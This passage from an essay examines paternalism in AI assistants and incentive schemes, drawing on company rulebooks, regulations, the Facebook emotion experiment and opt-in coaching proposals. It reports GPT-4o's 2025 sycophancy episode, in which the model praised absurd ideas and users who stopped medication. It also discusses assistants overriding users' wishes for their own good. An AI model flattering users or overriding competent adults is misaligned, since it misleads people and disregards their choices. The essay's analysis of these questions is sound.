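Javaudin, Araldo and de Palma (2022), in *Large-Scale Allocation of Personalized Incentives*, work out such a scheme for commuting. Their regulator estimates how much each option is worth to each person, in money. The smallest payment that will get someone to switch is

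payment = value of the usual option − value of the new option.

If driving is worth €6 to a commuter and the bus €5.50, she will take the bus if she is paid 50 cents. With a fixed budget, the regulator looks for the changes in travel that reduce carbon dioxide emissions most per euro. Finding the best combination would take too long for a large population, so it uses a faster method that is provably close to the best.

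Javaudin and colleagues simulated this with census data from the Rhône department in France and a budget of €1,800 a day. The regulator paid about 3,500 commuters an average of 52 cents each, and emissions fell by 18 tons a day, or 3%. This worked so well because the regulator found people who hardly minded switching, but the simulation assumed that it knew everybody's preferences exactly. When it knew them only roughly, 59% of people accepted its offers, the average accepted payment was about €7, and the same budget cut emissions by only 3.8 tons a day.

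In the model, "social welfare" means the reduction in emissions. The commuters gain nothing, because the payment exactly makes up for their loss. The regulator acts for everyone who benefits from lower emissions, so paying the commuters isn't paternalism. It would be different if the city paid a lonely man €8 a week to attend a lunch club for his own good. If he wouldn't go for less than €8, he would rather do something else, so the city has to believe he is mistaken. It would be easier to justify paying him once, so that he could find out what the club was like.

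A payment respects his choice in one important way, since he can refuse it and keep everything he already had. But if the city first cuts everyone's benefits by €8 a week and then offers €8 for attending, it is in effect fining people who stay at home.

Payments also influence poor people more than rich people. If a poor resident would give up an evening for €2 and a rich one only for €20, the regulator can change ten poor people's evenings for the price of one rich person's. Each of the ten has agreed, but most of the people who change their plans will be poor. Money can also spoil a social occasion. The club's other members might think differently of a friendly newcomer if they learned that the city was paying him to be there.

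Personalized payments are larger for reluctant people, so some people will fake reluctance. In earlier models, they could cheat easily by reporting false preferences. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026), the regulator learns from what people do, so cheats have to behave as if their false preferences were real.

Suppose Carla enjoys the lunch club €3 more than staying at home, so she would go even if she weren't paid. Reluctant residents get €5. If she could get this simply by claiming to be reluctant, she would be €5 a week better off. But people in the model choose partly at random, and somebody whose payment exactly covers her reluctance attends only half the time. To keep up the pretence, Carla has to miss half the weeks. Her average benefit is (€3 + €5) ÷ 2 = €4, only €1 more than if she were honest. She also has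 to spend some unpaid weeks at home before the regulator decides she is reluctant.

Araldo and colleagues find that a regulator may benefit from being slow to tell people apart, even though it then makes more mistakes about what to pay honest people. This is reassuring for a scheme to cut traffic, but a scheme against loneliness carries more risk, because Carla cheats by staying at home, and the regulator can learn about her only by recording how she spends her evenings. Araldo and colleagues want public authorities to fix and announce their rules in advance, since citizens would otherwise see the payments as arbitrary. Carla would then know how much she could earn by seeming reluctant, but her neighbours would also know what the city was paying people to do.

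## Who should set the target?

A planner needs numbers that can't be derived from a theorem, such as the weight on autonomy or the most control anyone may lose. Someone has to make similar decisions for the city's assistant in everyday cases. If a resident has spent ten evenings in a row alone, the assistant could say nothing, mention the choir once, or bring it up every week until she goes.

Six kinds of people or institutions could plausibly write this ten-evening rule.

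| Who decides | What they know best | Whom they answer to | How they tend to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Her own life and wishes | Herself | Keeps the default, or ignores effects on others |
| The developer | How the system behaves | Owners, customers and regulators | Mistakes what people like for what helps them |
| Experts | What helps people on average | Mainly other experts | Disagree, or treat one theory as settled |
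| An elected government | Problems that residents share | Voters, every few years | Imposes the majority's tastes, or protects its own power |
| A public panel | What ordinary people think after discussion | Nobody, once it has finished | Misses small groups, or has its advice ignored |
| Separate communities | Local habits and needs | Their members, or only their leaders | Control their own members and neglect outsiders |

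The user is the obvious first choice. Ruth knows whether her ten evenings were miserable or a welcome rest, and most of the harm falls on her if she sets the rule badly. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes guidance that users have authorized from guidance that technocrats impose on them, and would let people choose a system that simply follows instructions. But somebody has to write the default rule, and most people keep it. Ruth also can't decide through her own settings how a shared news feed ranks posts or who gets the last seat at the lunch club.

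### What the companies have written

Developers currently write most of these rules. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which says Claude should give weight to a user's long-term flourishing as well as to immediate interests, but "without being paternalistic or dishonest". If someone says his boss will fire him unless he fixes some code, Claude might notice the stress and consider whether to mention it. If he wants the bug fixed in a way that Claude thinks is wrong, Claude can object but should then try to do it his way, because users have a right to decide matters within their own lives.

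For the ten-evening rule, this probably means mentioning the choir and dropping the subject if Ruth isn't interested. But Anthropic doesn't specify a number of evenings or reminders. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, which can go wrong in situations nobody foresaw, though they accept that judgment is harder to predict and check. They also consider reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude has to estimate whether each person would.

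OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one its models should pursue on their own. If models obeyed only the instructions they considered good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." The models instead follow a chain of command. A few hard rules come first, then instructions from developers and users, which can override a larger set of defaults. For example, the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first making the user justify the idea.

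OpenAI's stated approach is the less paternalistic of the two, but the company still makes many decisions about what is good for people. It promises to optimize replies for "user benefit" instead of revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", so someone at OpenAI has to decide which time is beneficial. *Positive Alignment* says that a December 2025 update to the Model Spec also included the directives "love humanity, be curious, be warm". Warmth is the default unless users ask for a different tone.

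OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the rules for their models, so outsiders can tell whether a strange reply is intended or a fault. But the companies decide when to change those rules. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts and from earlier versions of Claude, but had no obligation to follow it. An unhappy customer can switch to another company, but if a city has bought one assistant for everybody, an unhappy resident would have to persuade the city to change it.

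Critics also object to the content of Anthropic's document. An article in Lawfare calls it "aggressively 'WEIRD'" (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) because it puts so much emphasis on individual privacy, self-determination and wellbeing. *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, by Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, recommends that Anthropic anchor its undefined ethical terms in human rights law, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. That would give the rules a source outside the company and settle some cases. Under Article 20, for example, nobody may be compelled to belong to an association, which counts against compulsory lunch clubs. But human rights law mostly sets limits, and it gives no guidance on how often an AI should mention a choir.

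### Too flattering, then too cold

OpenAI's history shows how a company sets such a target in practice. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised absurd business ideas and congratulated people who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check. In a small test before the launch, users seemed to like the new version, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users, whose preferences it could count, and later called this the wrong decision.

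When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, many users found it cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. OpenAI had trained the new model to flatter less, and reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to under 6% in its tests. Within days OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying subscribers, and it then made GPT-5 warmer with small touches such as "Good question". It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that was probably still hundreds of thousands of people.

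The people who objected to flattery in April and those who missed it in August may have been different people. If so, no single level of warmth would have satisfied everyone. Joanne Jang of OpenAI's behaviour team had already said in February 2025, according to The Decoder, that the company couldn't create one model with standards of behaviour that everybody in the world would love.

The company corrected both mistakes faster than a parliament could have debated them. But it was responding to public complaints and subscriptions, so people had little influence if they didn't notice that flattery was harming them, or that they were better off without it. Complaints in the first week also don't show what people will want later. In Kirk's trial, people's preference for a warm chatbot over a cold one shrank by more than half after twenty sessions.

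### Laws about ends and laws about means

Governments can overrule companies, and China has done so in unusual detail. Its rules on "anthropomorphic interactive services", which include AI companions, took effect in July 2026. As The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, summarizes them, these services must not:

- threaten national security or honour, or violate core socialist values;
- encourage suicide or self-harm;
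- cater excessively to emotional dependence or addiction;
- offer virtual partners or relatives to minors.

Companies must also remind users who seem too reliant on a chatbot that it isn't a person, and must intervene if a user appears to be in extreme distress. A more detailed draft from December 2025 would have required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use and prohibited companies from designing chatbots with the goal of replacing social interaction.

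The newspaper describes an 84-year-old woman in Hubei province who spent up to ten hours a day watching videos with an AI character, paid thousands of yuan for the service and wrote him love letters by hand. Reminding her that he isn't real is soft paternalism, since she may not have understood this. But if she understands it and would still rather write to him than play cards with her neighbours, a company that keeps intervening for her own good is practising hard paternalism.

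Several of these rules only prevent harm, such as the ban on encouraging suicide, which most countries would accept. The requirement about socialist values goes much further. *Positive Alignment* points out that Chinese law already imposes it on generative AI and recommendation systems in general, and that researchers have built tests to help companies comply. The Communist Party officially lists twelve core values, including harmony, patriotism and friendship. The government has therefore chosen some of the ends that a companion's conversations should serve, and users can't vote it out of office.

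The European Union's AI Act (2024) mainly restricts means. Article 5 bans an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. Its aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It thereby causes them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
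4. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation in harmful ways. Neither ban prescribes how much Europeans should socialise. A company could build one assistant for people who prefer solitude and another for people who like parties, provided neither manipulated people into serious harm. The manipulation ban covers effects as well as aims, so it could also apply to some software not intended to distort people's choices.

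But hiding Martin's railway game plausibly meets the first three conditions and not the fourth, because he came to no serious harm. Article 5 would therefore probably allow the deception because it worked, although consumer or data protection law might still forbid it. Anyone who thinks paternalism wrongs people even when it succeeds will find the Act too permissive.

Even under the Act, regulators need some idea of a good life to recognize significant harm. That idea can be much less specific than a list of official values, because most people agree that bankruptcy and self-harm are bad even if they disagree about the value of joining a choir.

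Voters can at least remove an elected government that steers them badly. But a city council that ran the assistant would control something that talks to voters every evening. A mayor would be tempted to have it praise the new bus lanes, and might also prefer a rule that made people feel content by polling day to one that helped them slowly over ten years.

### Happiness in return for subsidies

A government could also set a target for companies without setting one for citizens. In *Rethinking EU AI policy*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) summarize such a proposal from the Oxford Internet Institute. They argue that the public gets little in return for supporting AI companies through tax breaks, funding, privileged access to land, water and electricity, and weaker regulation. They would require companies that want subsidies to predict measurable benefits for public happiness, and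 would then hold them accountable for delivering those benefits.

The proposal relies on three determinants of happiness from psychological research. Relatedness means lasting bonds with other people and a connection with nature. Competence means acting effectively and meeting challenges. Autonomy means that people endorse their own actions and don't experience them as imposed. Wachter and colleagues see all three at risk, for example when a chatbot replaces friends or students lose skills by relying on AI.

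This would change companies' incentives, because EU policy now mostly aims to reduce risks. Companies that don't want public money could ignore it. The test would also be demanding. A company that had promised lasting gains from the advice in Luettgau's trial would have failed it.

A worthwhile benefit could also be too small to measure. Suppose a government gives an AI company £130 million. At the British Treasury's price of £13,000 per WELLBY, the company has to produce

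£130,000,000 ÷ £13,000 = 10,000 WELLBYs.

In a city of a million people, that is an average gain of 0.01 points of life satisfaction for one year, or 0.005 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 2. A trial would need about 628,000 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting this effect, which is more people in total than the city has. Data from the city could therefore fail to show whether the company had delivered everything it promised or nothing.

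Officials could reduce this problem by measuring something closer to the product, such as how often its users see friends. That would bring back the usual difficulty with proxies, and each company would have a reason to propose the proxy it expected to do well on. So the government would need to choose the measure itself or appoint someone independent to do it.

### How far experts agree

Experts on wellbeing might seem the natural people to ask. In February 2025, Barrington-Leigh, Frijters and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and wellbeing*, reported the views of 26 members of the World Wellbeing Panel, most of them economists or other social scientists. They responded to two statements:

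| Statement | Agree or completely agree | Neither | Disagree or completely disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI since 2000 have, overall, improved human wellbeing | 4 | 17 | 5 |
| Strong government regulation of AI is critical to positive future impacts on wellbeing | 14 | 8 | 4 |

Many of the 17 in the middle thought there wasn't enough evidence to decide, which is reasonable. Most trials of chatbots and loneliness also came later. But the second statement divided the panel for reasons that more trials won't remove. Barrington-Leigh, Beatton and colleagues (2025) published the panel's comments under the same title, and these show how differently the members think about markets and governments.

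Mariano Rojas completely agreed with strong regulation. He argued that people can't be expected to choose what is good for them when they barely understand a product that has almost complete information about them. Gigi Foster doubted that a government would know better than markets, and suggested that civic organizations hold public debates instead. Paul Frijters completely disagreed with strong regulation because AI can be developed anywhere in the world and no authority could enforce the rules. Francesco Sarracino called for international rules. He didn't want to leave the decision to a few very rich individuals or to governments, since either could use AI to control people.

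The experts agreed more about what makes people happy. Foster, Frijters and Arthur Grimes all thought that personal relationships matter a great deal, and Frijters considered consumer convenience rather unimportant. That would help the city decide to target loneliness rather than faster shopping. It wouldn't help much with the ten-evening rule, because knowing that friendship is good for most people doesn't show how far anyone may push Ruth towards it. Barrington-Leigh and colleagues found that only one panel member offered a specific policy, which was to ban advertising that targets individuals using profiles of their past activity.

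Professional standards may be a better way to use expertise. *Positive Alignment* describes a proposal by Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to align each AI system with the norms of its social role instead of with people's preferences. A tutoring system would follow the ethics of teaching, and a mediator would have to be impartial. Many professions already have rules against misusing the trust of the people they serve. But the city's assistant does parts of many jobs, and their standards can conflict. A librarian who knew that Ruth had spent ten evenings alone would probably keep quiet, while a social worker might have a duty to ask about it.

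### Asking the public

The best-known attempt to let the public write an AI's rules is *Collective Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic ran with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, in 2023. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the adult population, proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The organizers turned the proposals with broad support into a constitution, which overlapped by roughly half with the one Anthropic's staff had written.

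The researchers then trained one model on each constitution. The public's model was less biased on nine social dimensions and performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics. When users raised contentious topics, it more often reframed the matter positively instead of refusing. Both were research models that Anthropic did not sell. When the company released Claude 3 the following year, it added one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights.

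The voters formed two opinion groups, and the organizers kept only the statements that both groups supported. This excluded a proposal to put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another to put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. The method is a sensible way to find common ground, but it left whoever trained the model to decide between liberty and collective welfare, which is the question a planner most needs the public to answer.

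OpenAI later surveyed more than a thousand people worldwide about how its models should behave. *Positive Alignment* reports that the company changed parts of the Model Spec where public opinion differed from its rules, and rejected other proposals it considered too risky, such as allowing customized political content and erotica. Those refusals may have been wise, but they show that OpenAI consulted the public and kept the final decision for itself.

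A panel can also miss the people a rule affects most. If 1% of the city's residents are deaf and the panel is 100 residents drawn at random, the chance that none of them is deaf is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Reserving places would help only the groups the city had thought of. A panel that meets for two weekends also can't respond to faults that appear six months later. To have a lasting effect, it would need the power to reconvene and to have its decisions carried out.

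### Many centres of authority

*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, rejects letting a single authority set the target. It argues that reasonable communities disagree about the good life, and that these disagreements don't reliably go away. What helps people flourish also depends on local knowledge that no central body has, and nobody can write instructions that cover every future situation, just as no contract between two companies can. The paper concludes that central bodies can enforce some safety rules, but that trying to define the good life centrally will end in paternalism or authoritarianism.

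The paper's alternative is a set of adaptable base models with separate sets of values on top. A community could write its own set, and people who disagreed could leave with a copy and change the parts they disliked. Companies and charities could sell others, so a parent might buy a "Homeschooling Alignment Package" from an educational charity. Governments could set broad outcomes and license private regulators to check that they are met. The paper also cites Sorensen and colleagues, who found that standard alignment training made models' answers less varied and less like the spread of human opinion. If that holds generally, a single model for everyone would narrow the range of views even if no one intended it.

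Letting each group set its own version of the ten-evening rule has advantages. Members of the deaf club might count an evening of signing to friends over video as company, which the city's programmers might not have considered. A monastery could turn the reminders off. Groups could also learn from the results of each other's rules, much as Mill hoped people would learn from experiments of living.

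But a community can be as paternalistic as a state. Suppose a strict religious group gives its AI assistant values that steer teenagers away from friends outside the faith. A 16-year-old who has lost her faith can't easily choose another assistant if her parents control her phone. The freedom to leave protects adults with money and friends elsewhere much better than it protects her. The paper would anchor models to values that at least don't preclude liberty and pluralism, but then someone above the community has to decide when it has gone too far and be able to overrule it. The paper acknowledges that no one can do this from a neutral standpoint.

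Separate communities also make the city's original aim harder to achieve. If each group's assistant recommends that group's own events, people may be less lonely but still have few friends in other groups. Conflicts can also arise between neighbours from different communities. If a drummer lives above a nurse who works nights, and their assistants have different values, each assistant may encourage its own user to stand firm. The paper suggests new forms of arbitration for conflicts between AI systems, but the arbitrator would need rules that both neighbours had reason to accept.

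Rojas's worry applies to a market in values. A parent can't judge a homeschooling package by reading a few conversations, so the most popular package may just be the most agreeable one. The paper proposes that auditors check whether each package upholds the values it advertises, but acknowledges that this would be complex to measure.

### What people would want if they knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a target that none of these parties would choose directly. He thought a superintelligent AI powerful enough to shape the future should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". One of his aims was to give people no reason to fight over who programs the AI, since every programmer would give it the same instruction.

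In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instruction without getting him what he wants. At scale, the AI would model how each person's wishes would develop with more knowledge and reflection, then look for wishes on which people would agree. Yudkowsky wanted it to require more agreement to steer people into a narrow future than to block something. He also thought it should consider how certain its predictions were and how far the predicted wishes were from anything people would recognize today.

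This approach addresses a weakness in voting and surveys, which record people's mistakes along with their values. For example, if the psychiatrists' view of homosexuality in 1952 rested on false beliefs, better-informed people would have dropped it before 1973.

But someone still has to do the idealizing. The philosopher David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that people can't fully know what different lives are like without living them, and that living one changes how they experience the next. Suppose the AI models a better-informed Martin by giving him a simulated year at the chess club, then a year of designing railways with experts. He might come out devoted to company, but if the railway year came first, he might find the club dull. Both versions of him have had the same experiences, so neither is better informed, and the programmer has to choose the order.

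The programmer also has to decide how much agreement is enough. If 70 of 100 better-informed residents would want the weekly reminder, the assistant sends it if the threshold is 60% but not if it is 80%. Somebody also has to decide whose wishes to include. Yudkowsky proposed including everyone alive, which leaves out animals and future generations unless living people would care about them. Two programmers with good intentions could therefore build different machines and both claim to serve humanity's true wishes. *Positive Alignment* counts Yudkowsky's proposal among its predecessors, but doesn't assume that human flourishing has one coherent endpoint for an AI to find.

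In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), Isaiah Berlin warned that rulers who claim to know what people's "real" selves want can ignore people's actual wishes, and even bully them. Protest cannot refute this claim, because the ruler can reply that the protesters would agree if they knew more. A superintelligent AI might be right about what people would want far more often than any ruler has been, but the protesters would have no way to check.

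On a small scale, people can check an AI's predictions about what they would want. If the assistant predicts that Ruth would welcome its weekly reminders after a month at the choir, it can tell her, and she can try the choir or reply that it has misjudged her. An AI that acted for an idealized humanity couldn't ask anyone, because the better-informed people it was trying to satisfy don't exist.

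## Do consent and the power to opt out settle the matter?

If Ruth knowingly agrees to the assistant's reminders and can stop them at any time, most objections to them disappear, because nobody has deceived her or replaced her judgment with their own. But companies often count clicking past a long document as agreement, and even Ruth's informed agreement doesn't cover anyone else.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

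For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 of its users saw, without telling them. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports the results. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Each time some users loaded their feed, the software left out each of their friends' positive posts with a probability between 10% and 90%. For other users, it did the same with negative posts. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The missing posts were still on the friends' own pages, but users had no reason to look for them there.

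Users who saw fewer positive posts wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand, an effect of 0.02 SD. The average post was about 40 words, so this is one word in roughly 25 posts, or about five weeks of posting at the participants' usual rate. Users who saw fewer negative posts changed by a similar amount in the opposite direction. These effects are on what people wrote, which may not match how they felt, since someone may just sound less cheerful when nobody else is being cheerful. National Geographic (2014) also raised a concern about what might happen to a severely depressed person in the group that saw fewer positive posts, and the small average effect doesn't resolve that concern.

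Facebook's experiment wasn't paternalistic, because its aim was to find out whether emotional posts were more engaging. But a company that wanted to cheer people up could use the same method, and would have the same difficulty showing that they had agreed to it.

Kramer and colleagues wrote that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy, but *Facebook added 'research' clause to user agreement 4 months after experiments began* (Vincent, 2014) reports that the policy didn't mention research until May 2012. Facebook replied that it had always asked permission to use people's information to improve its services, whether or not the policy contained that word. The missing word probably matters less than this exchange suggests, because even with it, a careful reader wouldn't have learned that Facebook might hide her friends' good news, and she couldn't have refused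 without leaving the site. If Facebook had labelled the posts instead of hiding them, she could at least have ignored the labels.

Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, decided that its ethics rules didn't apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. Verma, the editor of the journal that published the paper, later wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook had no obligation to follow the federal rules on research, but that its methods may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

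### "Everyone does it"

Defenders of the experiment replied that websites change what people see all the time, which shows that the practice is common but not that it is acceptable. HIIG's *All the world's a laboratory* reports that the psychologist Tal Yarkoni thought "manipulation" was too strong a word for such a small effect, since online platforms constantly nudge people in similar ways without consent. In *We Experiment On Human Beings!*, Rudder (2014), a founder of the dating site OkCupid, told readers that anyone who uses the internet is the subject of hundreds of experiments at any given time.

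The bioethicist Michelle Meyer makes a better argument in *New York Times Op-Ed on the A/B Illusion* (2015). She imagines a chief executive who suspects that her employees would save more for retirement if they knew what colleagues their age were saving. Few people would object if the executive sent this information to everybody on a hunch, but people are outraged if she sends it to a random half of them to find out whether it works, even though the employees face no greater risk and the test can produce useful knowledge. Meyer calls this the A/B illusion. She adds that a company with conflicting evidence about whether its product harms users would be shirking its responsibility if it didn't try to find out.

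She limits the argument to low-risk tests of how a practice affects the people subject to it, when asking them first would spoil the result. She also wants an independent group to review such tests beforehand and researchers to tell participants afterwards, and thinks Facebook should have done both. Her comparison shows that testing a change can be better than imposing it on everyone untested, but not that the company was entitled to make the change at all.

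Strict rules for published research can also give companies a reason to keep running tests on users but stop publishing the results. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Informed Consent in Social Media Research* (2014) points out that Facebook attracted criticism because it tried to answer a general scientific question and published the answer. Private product tests get less scrutiny, although they probably pose more risk to users and benefit society less.

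### A coach you can overrule

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues propose an opt-in wellbeing mode meant to obtain clearer consent. Users would choose among three roles for the AI: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. Anderson and colleagues think that most assistants now act as concierges by default, even for people who would like to be challenged.

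Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a man's ambiguous romantic signals. An assistant that aims to please will tell her each time that he's probably just busy. Each reply may be reasonable, but after several weeks they have helped her avoid looking honestly at the relationship. An assistant in the role of a coach would point out the pattern. It would also have to explain briefly why it disagreed, citing the evidence or goals she had stated. She could then overrule it, change the goal or switch to another role. The company would have to disclose what each role was optimized for.

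Anderson and colleagues raise quite a strong version of the paternalism objection against their own position. The objection is that any system optimized for wellbeing builds in contested values, that its pushback can become coercive even if the company calls it coaching, and that the product's design can steer people towards one way of relating to it. They answer that users choose the role, see the reasons and can reverse the choice. They concede that some paternalism remains, because defaults, labels and interface framing still steer people, and they want someone to audit these too.

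Consent and the power to opt out are a good answer to the charge of paternalism when the user is a competent adult who actively chose the coach and can overrule it. But many of the people affected will not be in that position.

### People who don't really choose

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors, and varied the default. 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in, 82% remained donors when they had to opt out, and 79% agreed when there was no default and they had to choose. The choices were hypothetical, but they suggest that an opt-in system can miss many people who would say yes if asked directly.

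Suppose that 5% of the city's million residents would change the assistant's setting, whatever it was. If the coach is off at first, 50,000 people get it. If it is on at first, 950,000 do. The extra 900,000 have a coach because the city turned it on, and it would be misleading to say that they had consented. The city could avoid this by making each new user choose a role before starting. Even then, the wording on the screen would have some influence. People may feel that they ought to pick something called "wellbeing mode", since the alternative sounds bad for them.

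Some people can't give valid consent even if the city asks them directly. A parent can choose a role for a six-year-old. It is harder to say who should choose for a 15-year-old who has told the assistant that she is gay and doesn't want her parents to know.

People in crisis raise a different problem, because they can usually operate the controls. Anderson and colleagues cite press reports of people who stopped sleeping and whose delusions grew over days of conversation with a chatbot. Someone in that state could overrule the coach every time it suggested going to bed. Anderson and colleagues would have the assistant slow the conversation down, point out the pattern and suggest outside help, but not necessarily refuse to continue.

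A soft paternalist could support stronger measures, provided the person's choice really wasn't voluntary. Judging this is hard. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person can't make a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate the decision. The Act also says that an unwise decision doesn't by itself show this. An assistant would have to make the same judgment from text alone, for everyone. Say that 1% of a million users are in crisis, and that the software recognizes 90% of them but also flags 5% of everybody else:

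correctly flagged = 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000

wrongly flagged = 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500

Only about 15% of the people the assistant flags are in crisis. If it locked all of them out for the night, it would override more than five competent adults for every person it was right to stop. If it only asked whether they were all right and offered a phone number, the 49,500 mistakes would matter much less.

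### People who never agreed

Ruth's consent doesn't cover her sister. If the coach persuades Ruth to stop lending her sister money, this affects both of them, but only Ruth chose the coach. The Facebook experiment also affected people besides those whose feeds it changed. Somebody who announced an engagement that week may have received fewer congratulations because Facebook hid the news from some of her friends.

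Such effects can reach people in other cities. *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks* (Coviello, Sohn et al., 2014) used rain as a natural experiment. Rain changed the emotional content of people's Facebook posts, and also of posts by their friends in cities where it wasn't raining. The effects of a deliberate change to people's feeds can probably spread in the same way.

Opting out therefore offers limited protection. Suppose a fifth of residents choose the coach and each resident has ten close contacts. If people choose independently, the chance that someone who refused has at least one close contact who uses it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The city also can't easily tell her what she would be avoiding. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomized trials are a poor guide to outcomes that arise from how people affect one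 another, such as polarization.

But requiring everyone's agreement would be absurd. A man doesn't need his wife's permission to see a therapist, even if the therapist may encourage him to leave her. It seems more reasonable to distinguish advising Ruth about her own conduct from acting directly on someone else. The coach may tell Ruth to say no to her sister, but it may not hide her sister's messages or pass on what her sister said in confidence, because Ruth has no right to agree to those things on her sister's behalf. Some advice will still harm other people, so Anderson and colleagues also want limits on advice to protect those people.

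### Approval that the AI produced

OkCupid's experiments show how a system can create evidence in its own favour. The site told pairs of users with a 30% match score that their score was 90%. These users sent each other more first messages, and more of them reached four messages, which the company counted as a real conversation. OkCupid told them the correct score afterwards. If it had instead asked them whether the match was a good one, some would sincerely have said yes, and the company could have cited their answers as proof that its scores worked.

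A coach that changes what people want could earn approval in the same way. If users overrule it 20% of the time in the first month and 5% in the sixth, it may have learned what they care about. They may also have come to share its views or got tired of arguing, or those who disliked it may have left. The company can't tell from the drop alone which of these happened.

One partial remedy is to turn the coach off for a few weeks, with the user's advance agreement, and then ask her whether she wants it back. Her months with the coach would still influence her answer, but she would have had some time to hear other people's opinions and notice whether she missed it.

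### Binding yourself in advance

Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens, and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. People often make smaller arrangements of this kind. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up, but smokers who were offered the account were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who weren't, so it probably helped some people quit.

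Suppose Martin asks the assistant in February to lock his railway game every Tuesday until Easter because the chess club meets then. On the third Tuesday he comes home tired and tells it to unlock the game. Under Anderson and colleagues' proposal, he can always overrule the assistant, so the lock is only a reminder. If the assistant refuses, it follows his February request against his current wishes.

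This resembles the conflict between Martin's Sunday plan and his wishes on Tuesday, except that in February he made the request because he expected to feel like this. Unlocking the game would make that request useless in the only situation it was meant for. On the other hand, Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that a person who is bound only to himself isn't bound, since he can release himself whenever he likes. Martin may also have learned something since February. Perhaps another member has been unpleasant to him.

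A change of mind is different from a temptation. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young Russian who plans to give his future estates to the peasants but fears that he will lose his ideals. He signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. In middle age he does ask, because his values have changed and not because of a moment of weakness. An assistant that held people to a request like his first one could bind them for decades to ideals they no longer had.

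The assistant often can't tell a temptation from a change of mind, but a short delay can help. If Martin asks to cancel the lock, the assistant could follow his February request for that evening and let the cancellation take effect the next morning. He loses one evening of railways if he has really changed his mind, and will probably keep the lock if he was only tired. The same delay should apply to the original request, since people also make rash commitments, for example on New Year's Eve. A lock on something he might urgently need, such as his savings, would require an exception for emergencies. The assistant should refuse any arrangement that Martin could never undo or that its supplier talked him into.

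### Questions or answers

Koralus and the Cosmos Institute hope that an AI can avoid these conflicts by helping people to think instead of telling them what to do. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as the British government's "nudge unit", has tested something similar. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an online experiment with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants answered questions designed to provoke well-known biases, in one of four conditions:

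- no AI;
- an AI that they could consult by clicking;
- an AI that they had to send at least one message before answering;
- the same compulsory AI, but with instructions to ask questions that encouraged reflection and not to give answers.

In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club's meeting, and a library then offered a better room free. Without AI, people who had already paid the hotel $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel room than people who had paid a $30 deposit, although neither payment was refundable. With the compulsory AI that gave answers, the gap was 16 points. In another scenario, a taxi driver took the more reliable of two routes to the airport. If bad luck had made the passenger miss the flight, people without AI were 32 points more likely to switch to the worse route next time. This AI cut the effect to 10 points. It also greatly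 reduced the effect of a random number on people's guesses about how many babies are born in America each day.

But it made one bias worse. Participants chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and an expensive one that included the print edition. Some also saw a decoy, a print-only subscription at the same high price. The AI recognized the decoy as a sales trick but still sometimes recommended the combined subscription, which the decoy was meant to sell.
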